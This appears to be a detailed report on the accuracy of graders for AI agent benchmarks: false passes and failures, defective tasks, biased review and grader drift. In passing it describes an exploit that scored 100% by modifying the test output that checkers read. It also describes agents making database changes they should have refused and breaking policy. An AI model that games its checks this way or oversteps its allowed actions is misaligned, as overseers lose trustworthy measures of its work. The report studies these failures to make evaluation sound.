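| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 30% | 0.47 | 30% |

When GPT-4.1 mini failed a run, it was wrong about a third of the time, although that estimate rests on very few verdicts. It passed 92% of the bad runs. It agreed with the human labels on 58.4% of runs, compared with 56.8% for a rule that passed every run. When it graded the runs twice, it gave the same verdict on 98.2% of them.

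Im ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, only on the 120 labelled runs. It was far better than GPT-4.1 mini at catching bad runs, but it still passed some of them and failed 23% of the good ones. Adding the policy document to its prompt made it much stricter. With the document, it failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct on all three questions, compared with 11 without it. The same document had made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini.

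Im gives particular attention to "premature commitments", in which the agent changes the database when it should have refused. The annotators confirmed 11 of these. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, with or without the policy, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy passed 6. The boundary check necessarily caught all 11, because a premature commitment by definition includes an unexpected change to the database, and the check flags every such change. A fairer test is the full set of 53 wrong decisions about database changes, of which the check caught 24, compared with 40 for native scoring and 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy. Most of those it missed were changes that the task required but that the agent made with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

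Native scoring did best overall, but the annotators still disagreed with about a quarter of its failing verdicts. It is also the only one of the four evaluators that needs a complete answer key, which a company running an agent for real customers usually doesn't have.

### Whether the agent followed the policy

On the second question, all four evaluators agreed with the annotators less often than a rule that calls every run compliant would. That rule would agree on 68.8% of runs (weighted), the share the annotators judged compliant. The four evaluators agreed on 59.5% to 67.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document agreed on only 46%.

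A verdict can still be informative when its agreement falls below a trivial baseline. We estimate from the published figures that native scoring passed about 63% of the compliant runs and 30% of the others, which gives a J of about 0.33, compared with 0 for the always-compliant rule. For the boundary check and both versions of GPT-4.1 mini, J is about zero. These are rough estimates from 120 runs, but they suggest that native scoring carries some information about policy compliance and that the other three carry almost none.

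Even native scoring misses some violations. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that on the same airline tasks, 8% to 17% of database-changing calls violated policy even when the final state matched the answer key.

The human labels are also weakest on this question. The annotators first agreed on 65% of runs. They then decided together to judge compliance by the final state of the conversation, so that a misstep the agent later corrected would not count. After relabelling separately, they agreed on 74%, with a kappa of only 0.31. Im therefore doesn't rank the evaluators on policy compliance. A developer who sees a "policy violation" verdict from any of these evaluators has little evidence about how often such verdicts are right.

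### Tests that grade code

Coding benchmarks usually grade an agent's patch by running tests, so the grader can't misread the patch, but the tests themselves can be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. A year later, 26 of these 500 tasks (5.2%) still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

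These percentages count tasks, so they can't be read as a or b. A test that could reject some valid patches may still accept most of the valid patches that agents write, and a lenient test produces a false pass only when an agent submits a wrong patch that the test accepts.

How often a checker passes an agent that didn't solve the task depends on the agent. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, the related SWE-bench Pro, and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task, a false-pass rate of 100%. The official checkers relied on the output of tests run in a container that the agent or its patch could modify. Its designers built the exploit to defeat the checkers, so although it shows how badly they can fail, it doesn't measure how often they wrongly pass ordinary agents.

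Zhang and colleagues needed reliable official verdicts for an experiment, so they first tested the official checkers. For each SWE-bench Verified task, they submitted three patches: the reference solution, an empty patch, and the reference solution without one of the lines it adds. A sound checker should accept the reference solution and reject the empty patch. The correct verdict on the shortened patch is less certain, since the missing line may not matter. A person examined each case where the verdict contradicted the intended one. On some benchmarks, they also deleted individual checks from the checker to see whether any submitted solution would reveal that a check was missing.

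The tests exposed defects in official checkers, and the team used only the tasks that passed, including 138 from SWE-bench Verified and 58 from τ2-bench. For code, the method is much better at finding false passes than false failures, because the only patch known to be correct is the reference solution. The people who wrote the tests would normally have seen that solution, so a test that rejects every other valid fix would still accept it.

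The experiment tested checkers written by a model. Veritas is a set of instructions and tools that helps a coding agent write a checker for a task without seeing the solution or any attempts. With GLM-5.2 as the model, Veritas checkers agreed with the official verdicts at a kappa of 0.79 on τ2-bench and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. These figures count a missing verdict as an error. When the same model worked in seven ordinary coding tools, the kappa on τ2-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Some of those tools often failed to produce a working checker, especially on benchmarks with complicated environments. The checkers they did produce erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

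## How does a grader's error come to be recorded as the agent's?

Many evaluation reports mark each run pass or fail and count every fail against the agent. Suppose an airline agent moves a customer's flight correctly, but the report still lists the run as an agent failure. Several programs handled the run between the booking and the report, and each passed on only its own output, so whichever one made the mistake, the next received what looked like an ordinary failed run.

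### Where the cause gets lost

A grader can mark an agent down for work the agent did correctly, because the grader often reads a shortened version of the run. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Scale AI, a company that builds training data and evaluations, in which a model-based grader gave 0.5 out of 1 to a financial memo known to be perfect. The program that extracted the text had dropped the memo's charts. Once another model read the charts for the grader, the memo scored 0.98. Missing evidence can also hide an agent's mistakes. The grader had given credit for chart items it couldn't see, and with the charts available, it caught a model that had drawn a loss as a gain.

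The grader then compares the record with a reference, which may be wrong. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, found such a case in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. The instruction told the agent to analyse the file ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution read bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. An agent that followed the instruction would probably get different results and fail. A reference that was correct when written can also become wrong. Anthropic warns in its January 2026 guide for developers that the correct answers to research questions shift as the source material changes. In both situations the grader detects only that the agent's answer differs from the reference.

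A correct reference may still leave out valid solutions. Anthropic's guide gives the cabin upgrade on τ2-bench as an example and describes two similar faults. A task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. Several of METR's time-horizon tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

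Some runs end without any verdict because a service timed out or a program crashed, and the software may record these as failures too. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that the first runs of one model, GLM-5.3 flash, ended without producing any code. The model sometimes worked on a single turn for half an hour, but the software that connected it to the test sent nothing in the meantime, so the agent program gave up after about six minutes. A table of results would have suggested that the model couldn't write the programs, although it eventually passed 7 of the 13 tasks.

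The report then counts all these runs under one heading. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* argues that a timeout, an expired credential, an outdated copy of a database and a bad decision by the agent should not share a failure label.

### A classification of benchmark defects

Tu and colleagues sort the defects in a task's own files into four categories with 14 subcategories. Their tool, BenchGuard, asks language models to compare the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment, and to report where they conflict. The authors of ScienceAgentBench confirmed 12 of the defects it found:

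| Category | Typical defects | Confirmed in ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | wrong method, wrong data, wrong output format | 4 |
| Grading | rejects valid alternatives, checks something the instruction didn't ask for, uses a wrong tolerance | 1 |
| Instruction | incomplete, contradictory, impossible | 7 |
| Environment | missing packages, wrong file paths, too few resources | 0 |

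The task with the grading defect asked for drugs as SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures. But the grading script looked for the drugs' names, so it would have rejected an answer in the requested format.

Instruction defects make up a large share partly because BenchGuard assigns a defect to the instruction whenever it could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution. The mismatched data files count as an instruction defect for this reason, although changing the reference would also fix the task. Tu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that task authors tend to treat their own choices as obvious and forget to write them down. In one biology task, the reference solution removed two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five auditing models detected this, but the experts who had reviewed the task did not list it.

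This classification covers only defects in tasks. A review of runs needs additional labels for other problems, such as a temporary outage that crashed a run or a model-based grader that misread one valid record.

### Twenty-eight defects, mostly blamed on the model

Liu and colleagues logged grading defects while building ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents repair software that no longer runs or write engineering programs from a specification. Hidden test programs grade the work. The team found 28 defects in these tests and had at first attributed all but one of the resulting discrepancies to the model under test. Twenty-four of the defects made the tests reject correct work, and two made them accept incorrect work.

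Identical failures across different attempts revealed several defects. Three models produced the same foreign-currency figures, which contradicted a reference that included a scale factor the specification never defined. In another task, Claude Opus 5 scored 29 out of 31 at each of five levels of reasoning effort, missing the same two operations every time. Grader defects caused both misses, and after the team fixed them, the model scored 31 at all five levels.

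Agreement between models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference is wrong. Four models once agreed on a number that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the task had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring its area, and the grading program had not.

The team also solved each case with the method the specification prescribes and measured the error. Four of the benchmark's tolerances were too strict for that method to meet. Running the reference implementation through the grader hadn't revealed this, because that test compares the reference's output with itself, and the two match even when the reference is wrong.

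These counts show that even the people who wrote the graders, and had every reason to know their weaknesses, suspected the model first. The counts describe one team's audit, so they don't measure how often the graders failed a good run.

### Runs without a verdict

In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), teams of three agents work on software and data tasks. One agent plans, another edits the files, and a third, the Verifier, reads the requirements and the evidence and then passes or fails the work. A script also tests the result independently, and the paper uses the script as the reference to measure the Verifier's false-pass rate.

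The Verifier returned a verdict in only 1,083 of 2,025 runs. The other 942 had none because of software errors, timeouts or turns that the Verifier never finished. Of the runs with a verdict, 778 failed the script, and the Verifier passed 384 of those (49.4%). If we count the missing verdicts as fails and assume that all 942 runs failed the script, the Verifier passed 384 of 1,720 (22.3%). Kim and colleagues treat 49.4% as a measure of the quality of the verdicts that exist, and 22.3% as a conservative estimate for the whole system.

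The choice matters even more for comparing models. Each of three models served as the Verifier in 675 runs, and the published counts give these rates:

| Verifier | Runs without a verdict | False-pass rate, missing excluded | False-pass rate, missing counted as fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 122 | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 344 | 60% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 476 | 77% | 15% |

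Counting missing verdicts as rejections reverses the order of the three graders. Gemini 3 Flash approved bad work most often when it gave a verdict, but it gave so few verdicts that this count makes it look like the strictest.

Missing runs can reverse a comparison between agents in the same way. In another TeamBench experiment, one way of organising the team lost 48 of its 150 runs because usage quotas ran out. Its pass rate was 48.0% with the missing runs excluded and 32.7% with them counted as failures. The alternative scored about 40% under both rules, so Kim and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

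Excluding missing runs can also bias the results, because timeouts are probably more common on hard tasks and the remaining set may be easier. The agent itself causes some missing results. The small Qwen 3 models in TeamBench often wrote malformed tool calls or ran out of context, and Kim and colleagues count those runs as failures. A report should therefore give the number of missing verdicts for each agent, with their causes where the logs record them. Liu and colleagues do this for 37 runs that ended in connection or quota errors.

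### Why rereading the mismatches isn't enough

A developer who suspects the grader usually rereads the runs it marked as failures. In the running example, the grader reports 170 mismatches in 1,000 runs. If careful reviewers read all 170, they will overturn 90 and confirm 80, and the reported failure rate will fall from 17% to 8%. The true rate is 10%, because the agent also failed in 20 runs that the grader passed and nobody reread.

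This kind of review can raise an agent's score but never lower it. With perfect reviewers, the revised success rate is

θ + b(1 − θ)

which is too high whenever the grader passes any failed runs. For the agent in the example, the review still helps, since the error shrinks from 7 points to 2. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the grader's original score is 55% and the revised score is 60%, so the review doubles the error. With this grader, the review makes the score less accurate for any agent that truly succeeds on fewer than 80% of its runs.

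Medical researchers have studied a closely related method called discrepant analysis. They compare a new diagnostic test with an existing imperfect one, then use a further test only on patients for whom the two disagree. According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, researchers typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. If both tests make the same mistake, nobody finds it. The extra testing can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse, so the new test's measured accuracy can only stay the same or improve.

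Researchers still investigate disagreements between a new test and the reference test, but not all of them revise the results afterward. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 disagreements and could not resolve 34 of them, but the new test's agreement with positive reference results still improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated disagreements and reported the findings, but left the original accuracy figures unchanged.

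The same bias appears when a developer tests a grader against human labels and rechecks only the disagreements. Suppose the labeller from the section on human agreement, who is wrong 5% of the time, is compared with the grader from the running example, and an infallible expert settles every disagreement. The grader's true false-fail and false-pass rates are 10% and 20%. If the labeller and the grader err independently, the measured rates are 9.5% and 18%. If the grader repeats half of the labeller's mistakes, they are 8% and 15%. The recheck is still worth doing, because without it the measured false-pass rate would be about 43% even with independent errors.

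Rereading only an agent's mismatches has much the same structure. An agent usually ends a run by claiming success, so a mismatch means that the agent and the grader disagree. Nobody checks the passes, where the two agree.

Liu and colleagues found many more graders that rejected correct work than graders that accepted incorrect work, perhaps partly because people are more likely to investigate a failed run than a passed one. One of the two false passes they found was on a fluid-dynamics task, where the grader gave full marks to a 134-line program that ran no simulation and only evaluated formulas printed in the specification. The team withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the paper because of this discovery.

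Shi and colleagues deliberately looked for false passes. They had coding models write 603 grading programs, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. For 38 tasks, they corrupted the most important number in the finished document. None of the 38 grading programs failed the corrupted version. The score stayed at 1.0 in 25 cases and fell by at most 10.7% in the other 13.

### Reviewing one agent and not the other

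One-sided review does more harm when developers apply it only to their own agent. Suppose their agent truly succeeds on 90% of runs and a competitor's on 95%. The grader from the running example passes 83% of their agent's runs and 86.5% of the competitor's. After the developers reread their own agent's mismatches, its score rises to 92%, and it leads the stronger agent by 5.5 points. If they reread both agents' mismatches, the scores are 92% and 96%. The order is then correct, and the gap is 4 points instead of the true 5, as long as the false-pass rate is the same for both agents.

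Repairs to a benchmark can create the same imbalance. For example, the first section described fixes to CORE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5's score after those fixes is not fairly comparable with another model's score from before them.

Comparing both agents' runs can expose a fault that affects only one of them. Arize reports that an Anthropic engineer, Marius Buleandra, saw a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. The transcripts showed that the newer model habitually limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a bug in the evaluation software. After he fixed the bug, much of the gain disappeared. He would probably have missed the bug if he had reviewed only the newer model's failures, because it lowered the older model's score.

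### A review that covers both verdicts

A developer can avoid these biases without reading more runs:

1. Store each run as a pass, a mismatch or a missing verdict, and keep the full record along with whatever the grader received.
2. Draw a random sample from each of the three groups, with known probabilities. When comparing agents, use the same probabilities for all of them.
3. Shuffle the sampled runs and hide the grader's verdict, and the agent's name where possible.
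4. Ask reviewers whether the run met the standard, and let them answer "unresolved".
5. Lock those answers, reveal the verdicts, and look for the cause of each failure or wrong verdict: the agent, the instruction, the reference, the grader or its input, or the environment. More than one may apply.
6. Weight each answer by the number of runs it represents.

Hiding the script's verdict from reviewers matters because seeing it can sway them. Kim and colleagues asked three language models to judge 285 runs. When the prompt included the script's verdict, the models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.74. Without it, kappa fell to 0.07, and the share of runs that Gemini 3 Flash passed rose from 15% to 53%. People may be less suggestible than these models, but hiding the verdict takes almost no effort.

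The "unresolved" option keeps reviewers from guessing. Anthropic similarly advises letting model-based graders answer "Unknown" when they lack information.

In the running example, suppose the developer samples half of the mismatches and a tenth of the passes. With perfect reviewers, the expected result is:

| Grader's verdict | Runs | Runs read | Failures found | Each represents | Estimated failures |
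|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 170 | 85 | 40 | 2 runs | 80 |
| Pass | 830 | 83 | 2 | 10 runs | 20 |

The estimated failure rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, which is correct. Reviewers read 168 runs, two fewer than in the review that gave 8%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 42 failures in 168 runs, or 25%, because the sample heavily overrepresents mismatches.

Unresolved runs turn the estimate into a range. Suppose reviewers couldn't decide 10 of the 85 mismatches, including five real failures. Those 10 would represent 20 runs, so the failure rate would be between 9% and 11%, before allowing for sampling error. The developer can treat missing verdicts the same way when the record doesn't show what the agent achieved.

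A cause found in the fifth step usually needs to be fixed, and the fix should apply to every agent, including those that benefited from the fault. When Liu and colleagues fixed only the grader, they rescored the stored runs. When the fix added information to the instruction, they reran the agents, because the earlier attempts had been made without that information.

### What the review costs and what it leaves open

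Checking the tasks first is cheap. Tu and colleagues audited 50 biology tasks with five models for $14.38. Together, the models identified 20 of the 24 issues that experts had found, while the best single model identified 13. The models also reported many other findings, and a person sorted 272 of them in less than an hour. A defective task affects every run of it, so fixing it early saves reviewers from diagnosing the same fault repeatedly.

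Reading runs takes much longer. Assuming ten minutes per run, one reviewer would need 28 hours to read 168 runs, and a second independent reviewer would double the total hours. Long coding runs could take far more time.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% ± 3 points for these 1,000 runs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passes, because each failed run found in the sample of passes adds a full point to the estimated failure rate. There is about a 12% chance that the sample contains none of the 20 wrongly passed runs, in which case the estimate would be around 8%, the same as in the one-sided review. Within this procedure, the only way to make the estimate more precise is to read more passes.

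The 85 mismatches that nobody read remain ambiguous, although the developer now knows that about half of such verdicts are wrong. Reviewers can also misread the standard in the same way, and no sampling scheme would reveal that.

Some failures have no single cause. Suppose a booking service times out and the agent tells the customer to try again tomorrow. Rerunning the task with a working service would show whether the agent can complete the booking. Whether it should have retried on its own depends on what the developer expected. If the instruction doesn't cover retries, reviewers can reasonably blame the service, the agent or the instruction.

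## When a score changes between versions, has the agent changed or the grader?

A grader passes 83% of an airline agent's runs before an update to the agent and 79% after it. If the grader's error rates are still those from the running example (a = 10%, b = 20%), the agent's true success rate has fallen from 90% to 84%. But if the grader now fails 14% of good runs instead of 10%, the pass rate would drop to 79% even if the agent is as good as before.

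The false-fail rate can rise for two reasons. The company that hosts the grader may have replaced the underlying model without notice, or the grader may be the same but misread the updated agent's writing or actions more often. A developer can detect a changed grader by having it grade old runs again, but this doesn't show how an unchanged grader handles the new agent.

### Grading the same outputs again

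An anchor set is a collection of outputs with human labels. The current grader rescores the outputs at regular intervals. Because the outputs and labels are fixed, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the grader.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor based on this idea for products whose outputs a language model grades continuously. The same logic applies to agents, although Li tested the monitor on assistant answers and summaries of Reddit posts, not on agent runs. The grader also scored each output on several rubrics instead of passing or failing it.

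Li's main configuration has 200 anchors. After every five outputs from the product, the monitor picks an anchor at random, has the current grader score it, and subtracts the human score to get the gap. Before monitoring starts, Li calculates the baseline, which is the grader's average gap over all the anchors.

To decide whether the gap has moved, the monitor keeps a running total that works like a gambler's winnings. The total starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

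1 + λ(baseline gap − new gap)

Both gaps are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is the bet size, which depends only on earlier anchors. This total grows if the grader has become harsher. A second total, with the sign reversed, grows if the grader has become more lenient.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and λ is 1. An anchor with a gap of 0.4 multiplies the first total by 1.1, and one with a gap of 0.6 multiplies it by 0.9. If the grader hasn't changed, the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often someone checks it. The assistant answers have five rubrics, so the monitor keeps ten totals. It raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% over the whole life of the monitor.

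Ordinary significance tests offer no such guarantee. According to Li, the usual practice is to compare the recent average gap with the baseline after every new observation, using a z-test at the 5% level. On streams where nothing had changed, this test raised a false alarm 75% of the time for assistant answers and 67% of the time for summaries, compared with 3% for Li's monitor on both. Each repetition of the test adds another chance of a false alarm, and 27 independent tests at the 5% level would be enough to produce a 75% false-alarm rate.

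### Deciding which one to blame

A second monitor uses the same kind of betting to watch the product. A cheap grader scores every output, the main grader scores about 30% of them, and the monitor raises an alarm when quality seems to have fallen on some topic. If the main grader has become harsher, this alarm can go off while the product is as good as ever. Li therefore combines the two alarms into one of three verdicts:

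- *None*: neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- *Judge*: the anchor monitor raised an alarm, either before the product monitor or no more than W outputs after it.
- *System*: the product monitor raised an alarm, and the anchor monitor didn't follow within W outputs.

The waiting period W allows time for a change in the grader to show up on the anchors. If the grader and the product have both changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because an alarm from a changed grader can't be trusted. A real decline in the product then goes unreported until someone recalibrates the grader.

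Li ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 outputs per condition, with a change after the 300th output. He imitated a silent version change by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most rubrics slightly more generously. The monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 streams of assistant answers, typically about 500 outputs after the change. (Another table in the paper gives 97%, probably because two of the alarms came before the change.) For summaries, it caught the change in 50 of 60 streams. With only 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it caught the change in 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

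None of these streams ended with the product blamed, but as Li acknowledges, this was a weak test. The product monitor responds only when scores fall, and a more generous grader makes them rise.

The harder test used a stricter prompt that told the grader, among other things, "when torn, choose the lower". On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores fell by up to 0.15 for assistant answers and 0.23 for summaries, enough to set off the product monitor. With W = 300, the verdict was still "judge" in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers, and in the other 10 it was the product. For summaries, Li reports 240 correct attributions out of 240, but the paper's table shows only 120 streams, all correct. The product had also declined in half of the streams, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict for those.

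The method depends on the anchors reaching their threshold quickly enough. With W = 50, correct attributions fall to 91 and 115 out of 120. In another test, Li lowered the grader's scores by 0.25 and used 50 anchors, re-scored once every 20 outputs. The product monitor usually reached its threshold long before the anchors did, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 streams of assistant answers.

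### What anchors miss

A steady anchor score shows that the grader is stable, not that it is accurate. The baseline is the grader's original gap, so a grader that was inaccurate at the start can stay equally inaccurate without triggering an alarm.

The monitor also tracks only the average gap, so it won't detect a grader becoming harsher on some outputs and more lenient on others by the same amount. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, the average correctness score for assistant answers moved by less than 0.01, but the two models gave different scores to 30% of the answers. For a pass/fail grader, a developer could reduce this problem by tracking the good and bad anchors separately, which amounts to tracking a and b.

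Li also notes that the human labels can become outdated if the standard changes, and that the anchors have little power to detect a grader that has changed on only one topic, because they cover all topics together.

If the old runs are still available, a developer who knows the grader has changed can restore a fair comparison with relatively little work by using the new grader on both versions. The developer can also reuse the human labels. Fiedler notes that the developer can estimate a replacement grader's error rates just by having it grade the existing calibration set.

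But using the same grader for both versions doesn't guarantee equal error rates. The anchors all predate the new version, so they can't show whether the grader misgrades the new version's runs more often than the old version's.

### One grader, two versions

If a and b are the same for both versions, a true difference of D appears as a difference of JD in the pass rates. This shrinkage, called attenuation, can hide an improvement, but as long as J is positive, it can't make the worse version look better.

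Grader error is differential when its rate depends on which agent produced the run. Suppose the grader's error rates are a_old and b_old on the old version and a_new and b_new on the new one. The differential error is

δ = (a_old − a_new)θ_new + (b_new − b_old)(1 − θ_new)

This is the number of points by which the new version's pass rate exceeds what the old error rates would have given it. It is positive when the grader has become easier on the new version's runs. With J as the grader's discrimination on the old version, the pass rates are

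old: b_old + Jθ_old
new: b_old + Jθ_new + δ

They differ by JD + δ. The true difference is D, so the error in the comparison is

δ − (1 − J)D

Now suppose the developer corrects both pass rates with the old version's error rates, by subtracting b_old and dividing by J. The old version's corrected rate is right. The new version's is θ_new + δ/J, so the comparison is now wrong by

δ/J

The correction removes the attenuation but enlarges the differential error. For example, suppose the true success rate is 58% for the old version and 60% for the new one. The grader wrongly fails 20% of both versions' good runs, and wrongly passes 30% of the old version's bad runs and 40% of the new version's. Then J = 0.5, the true difference D is 2 points, and the differential error δ is 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 points.

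| | Old version | New version | Difference | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 58% | 60% | +2 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 59% | 64% | +5 | 3 |
| Corrected with old error rates | 58% | 68% | +10 | 8 |

In the raw comparison, the differential error adds 4 points and attenuation offsets 1 of them. The correction removes that offset and doubles the 4 points to 8.

Reusing the old error rates helps when the true difference is large compared with δ. At J = 0.5, it makes the comparison more accurate only if δ is less than a sixth of the true difference when the differential error favours the better version, or less than half of the true difference when the error favours the worse version. These conditions are hardest to meet when the two versions are close, as successive versions of an agent often are.

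The raw comparison ranks the worse version higher if the differential error favours that version and is larger than JD. In the example, a differential error of just over 1 point against the new version would be enough to cause this.

### Thirty-five coding agents

How much this matters depends on the size of δ between real agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a September 2026 preprint, measured δ for 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All of them used mini-SWE-agent, a small program that lets a language model work on software through a command line, but they differed in the model, its settings or the version of the program. The study used 250 of the benchmark's issues, with the results of the repositories' own tests as reference labels. By those tests, the agents resolved between 20% and 78% of the issues.

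Three graders read each patch, the repository's name and the issue, but not the tests or the steps the agent had taken. A fourth grader, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts before the end, so the study reports its results separately.

| Grader | Median false-pass rate | Median false-fail rate | Comparisons with detectable differential error | Average error, raw | Average error, old error rates reused |
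|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% | 12 of 20 | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% | 9 of 20 | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% | 11 of 20 | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The medians don't show how widely false-pass rates varied between agents. GPT-6 Sol's ranged from 2% for one agent to 69% for another, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 7.5% to 95%.

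On the same issues, the graders accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its false-pass rate, compared issue by issue, averaged 0.82. The graders also accepted correct patches from stronger agents more often, but by a smaller margin, so J was lower for stronger agents. The second section of this report held a and b fixed when projecting how often mismatches would be wrong for better agents, but b can't be held fixed for coding agents like these.

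The author later added eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent, and found a higher correlation of 0.94. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to mini-SWE-agent, but the issues and graders were the same, so the result isn't evidence about other kinds of tasks.

It is unclear why stronger agents' failures are more convincing. The study tested whether the agent's final message sways the grader by showing graders each patch alone, with the agent's own message, and with the same agent's message from a different issue. Compared with the patch alone, adding the agent's own message changed the false-pass rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Advani found that confident wording did raise graders' scores on customer-service transcripts. The difference may be that those graders had to infer the outcome from the conversation,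 while the graders in this study could read the patch.

Another possible explanation is that stronger agents' failures are near misses. If so, one might expect graders to pass failed attempts more often on issues that many other agents solved. They did so less often on those issues, but more often on widely solved tasks in the web-browsing runs from Lù and colleagues.

### Successive releases

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compares 20 pairs of successive releases, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, selected before the verdicts were collected. With three graders, this gave 60 comparisons, and 32 of them (53%) had a detectable differential error. In simulations where the graders' errors depended only on the issue and on whether the patch was correct, about 1% of comparisons did.

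The graders usually favoured the newer version, overstating its advantage by 2.8 points on average. One comparison was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a later setup that used the same model at high effort and a newer version of mini-SWE-agent. The tests showed a change of −0.4 points, with an interval from about −5 to +4. GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, and both intervals excluded zero.

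Correcting each new version's pass rate with the old version's error rates raised the average size of the error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The correction divides by J, and the median J for each grader was between 0.19 and 0.38, so it multiplied any differential error by roughly 3 to 5.

The size of this increase is uncertain. Of the 2,000 resamples of the issues used to calculate an interval, 24.6% gave at least one old version a J of zero or below, where the correction is meaningless. Differential error is only part of the cause of the increase, because a J this small also magnifies sampling noise in the old error rates. Even simulated graders without differential error did 1.5 to 1.7 times worse after the correction. The real graders did 5.2 times worse, more than in any simulation. Claude Opus 5.5's average error rose much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points,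 on the issues it completed.

### How often the errors changed a decision

The raw verdicts were still useful for broad rankings. The study ranked all 35 agents by pass rate and by test results, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 to 0.79, depending on the grader. (Kendall's measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.)

No grader confidently preferred the worse version in any of the 60 comparisons. In eight cases, a grader's verdicts showed a significant improvement when the tests were inconclusive, and in three, the verdicts did not show an improvement that the tests established. In six of the eight, the tests also favoured the new version, but not by enough to rule out chance.

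In simulations without differential error, graders disagreed with the tests in about a third of comparisons, more than the 11 of 60 here. The rate was lower here because two errors partly cancelled. Attenuation hides real improvements, while the differential error in this sample mostly favoured newer versions, many of which really were better. The errors wouldn't cancel for an update that made an agent worse while making its failures more persuasive. We can't tell from this sample how often graders would approve such an update, because none of the 20 pairs had a clear decline.

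The reference labels are another weakness. GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of patches without seeing the test results or the graders' verdicts. It disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 patches that the tests had failed and most graders had accepted. Some of the apparent false passes may therefore be correct patches. GPT-5.5 didn't dispute more of these test results for strong agents than for weak ones, which suggests that bad tests don't explain the capability pattern. But GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may share the graders' mistakes. A human review has been prepared but not completed.

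The study is also a single-author preprint, and GPT-6 Sol substantially assisted with the design, analysis and writing. The code and individual verdicts are private, so other researchers can't check the calculations. I put more weight on the existence of differential error, which other studies have also found, than on the exact increase from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

### A confident reversal

A grader can rank the worse agent higher, even with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The two customer-service agents mentioned earlier from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working on the retail tasks from τ-bench. They are different companies' models rather than two versions of one agent, but the score difference is calculated the same way. The database check put GPT-4o 9.0 points behind. Three graders agreed on the order but exaggerated the gap, to between 11 and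 21 points. Another grader, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 12 to 24.

GPT-6 Sol's J on these conversations was only 0.11, so a true gap of 9 points contributes about 1 point to the difference in its pass rates. A differential error slightly larger than that could reverse the order, and the actual differential error was around 19 points.

Part of the difference came from agents calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which the policy forbids but the database check ignores. Claude did this an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, was prompted to judge whether the agent had followed the policy. Across the airline and retail tasks, it rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in about a third of them. It never cited the rule in its 236 rejections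 of GPT-4o's successful conversations.

Grader error rates measured on one of these agents are useless for correcting the other's success rate. Using them that way on the retail tasks produced an average error of 46 points and put three quarters of the corrected success rates outside the range from 0 to 100%.

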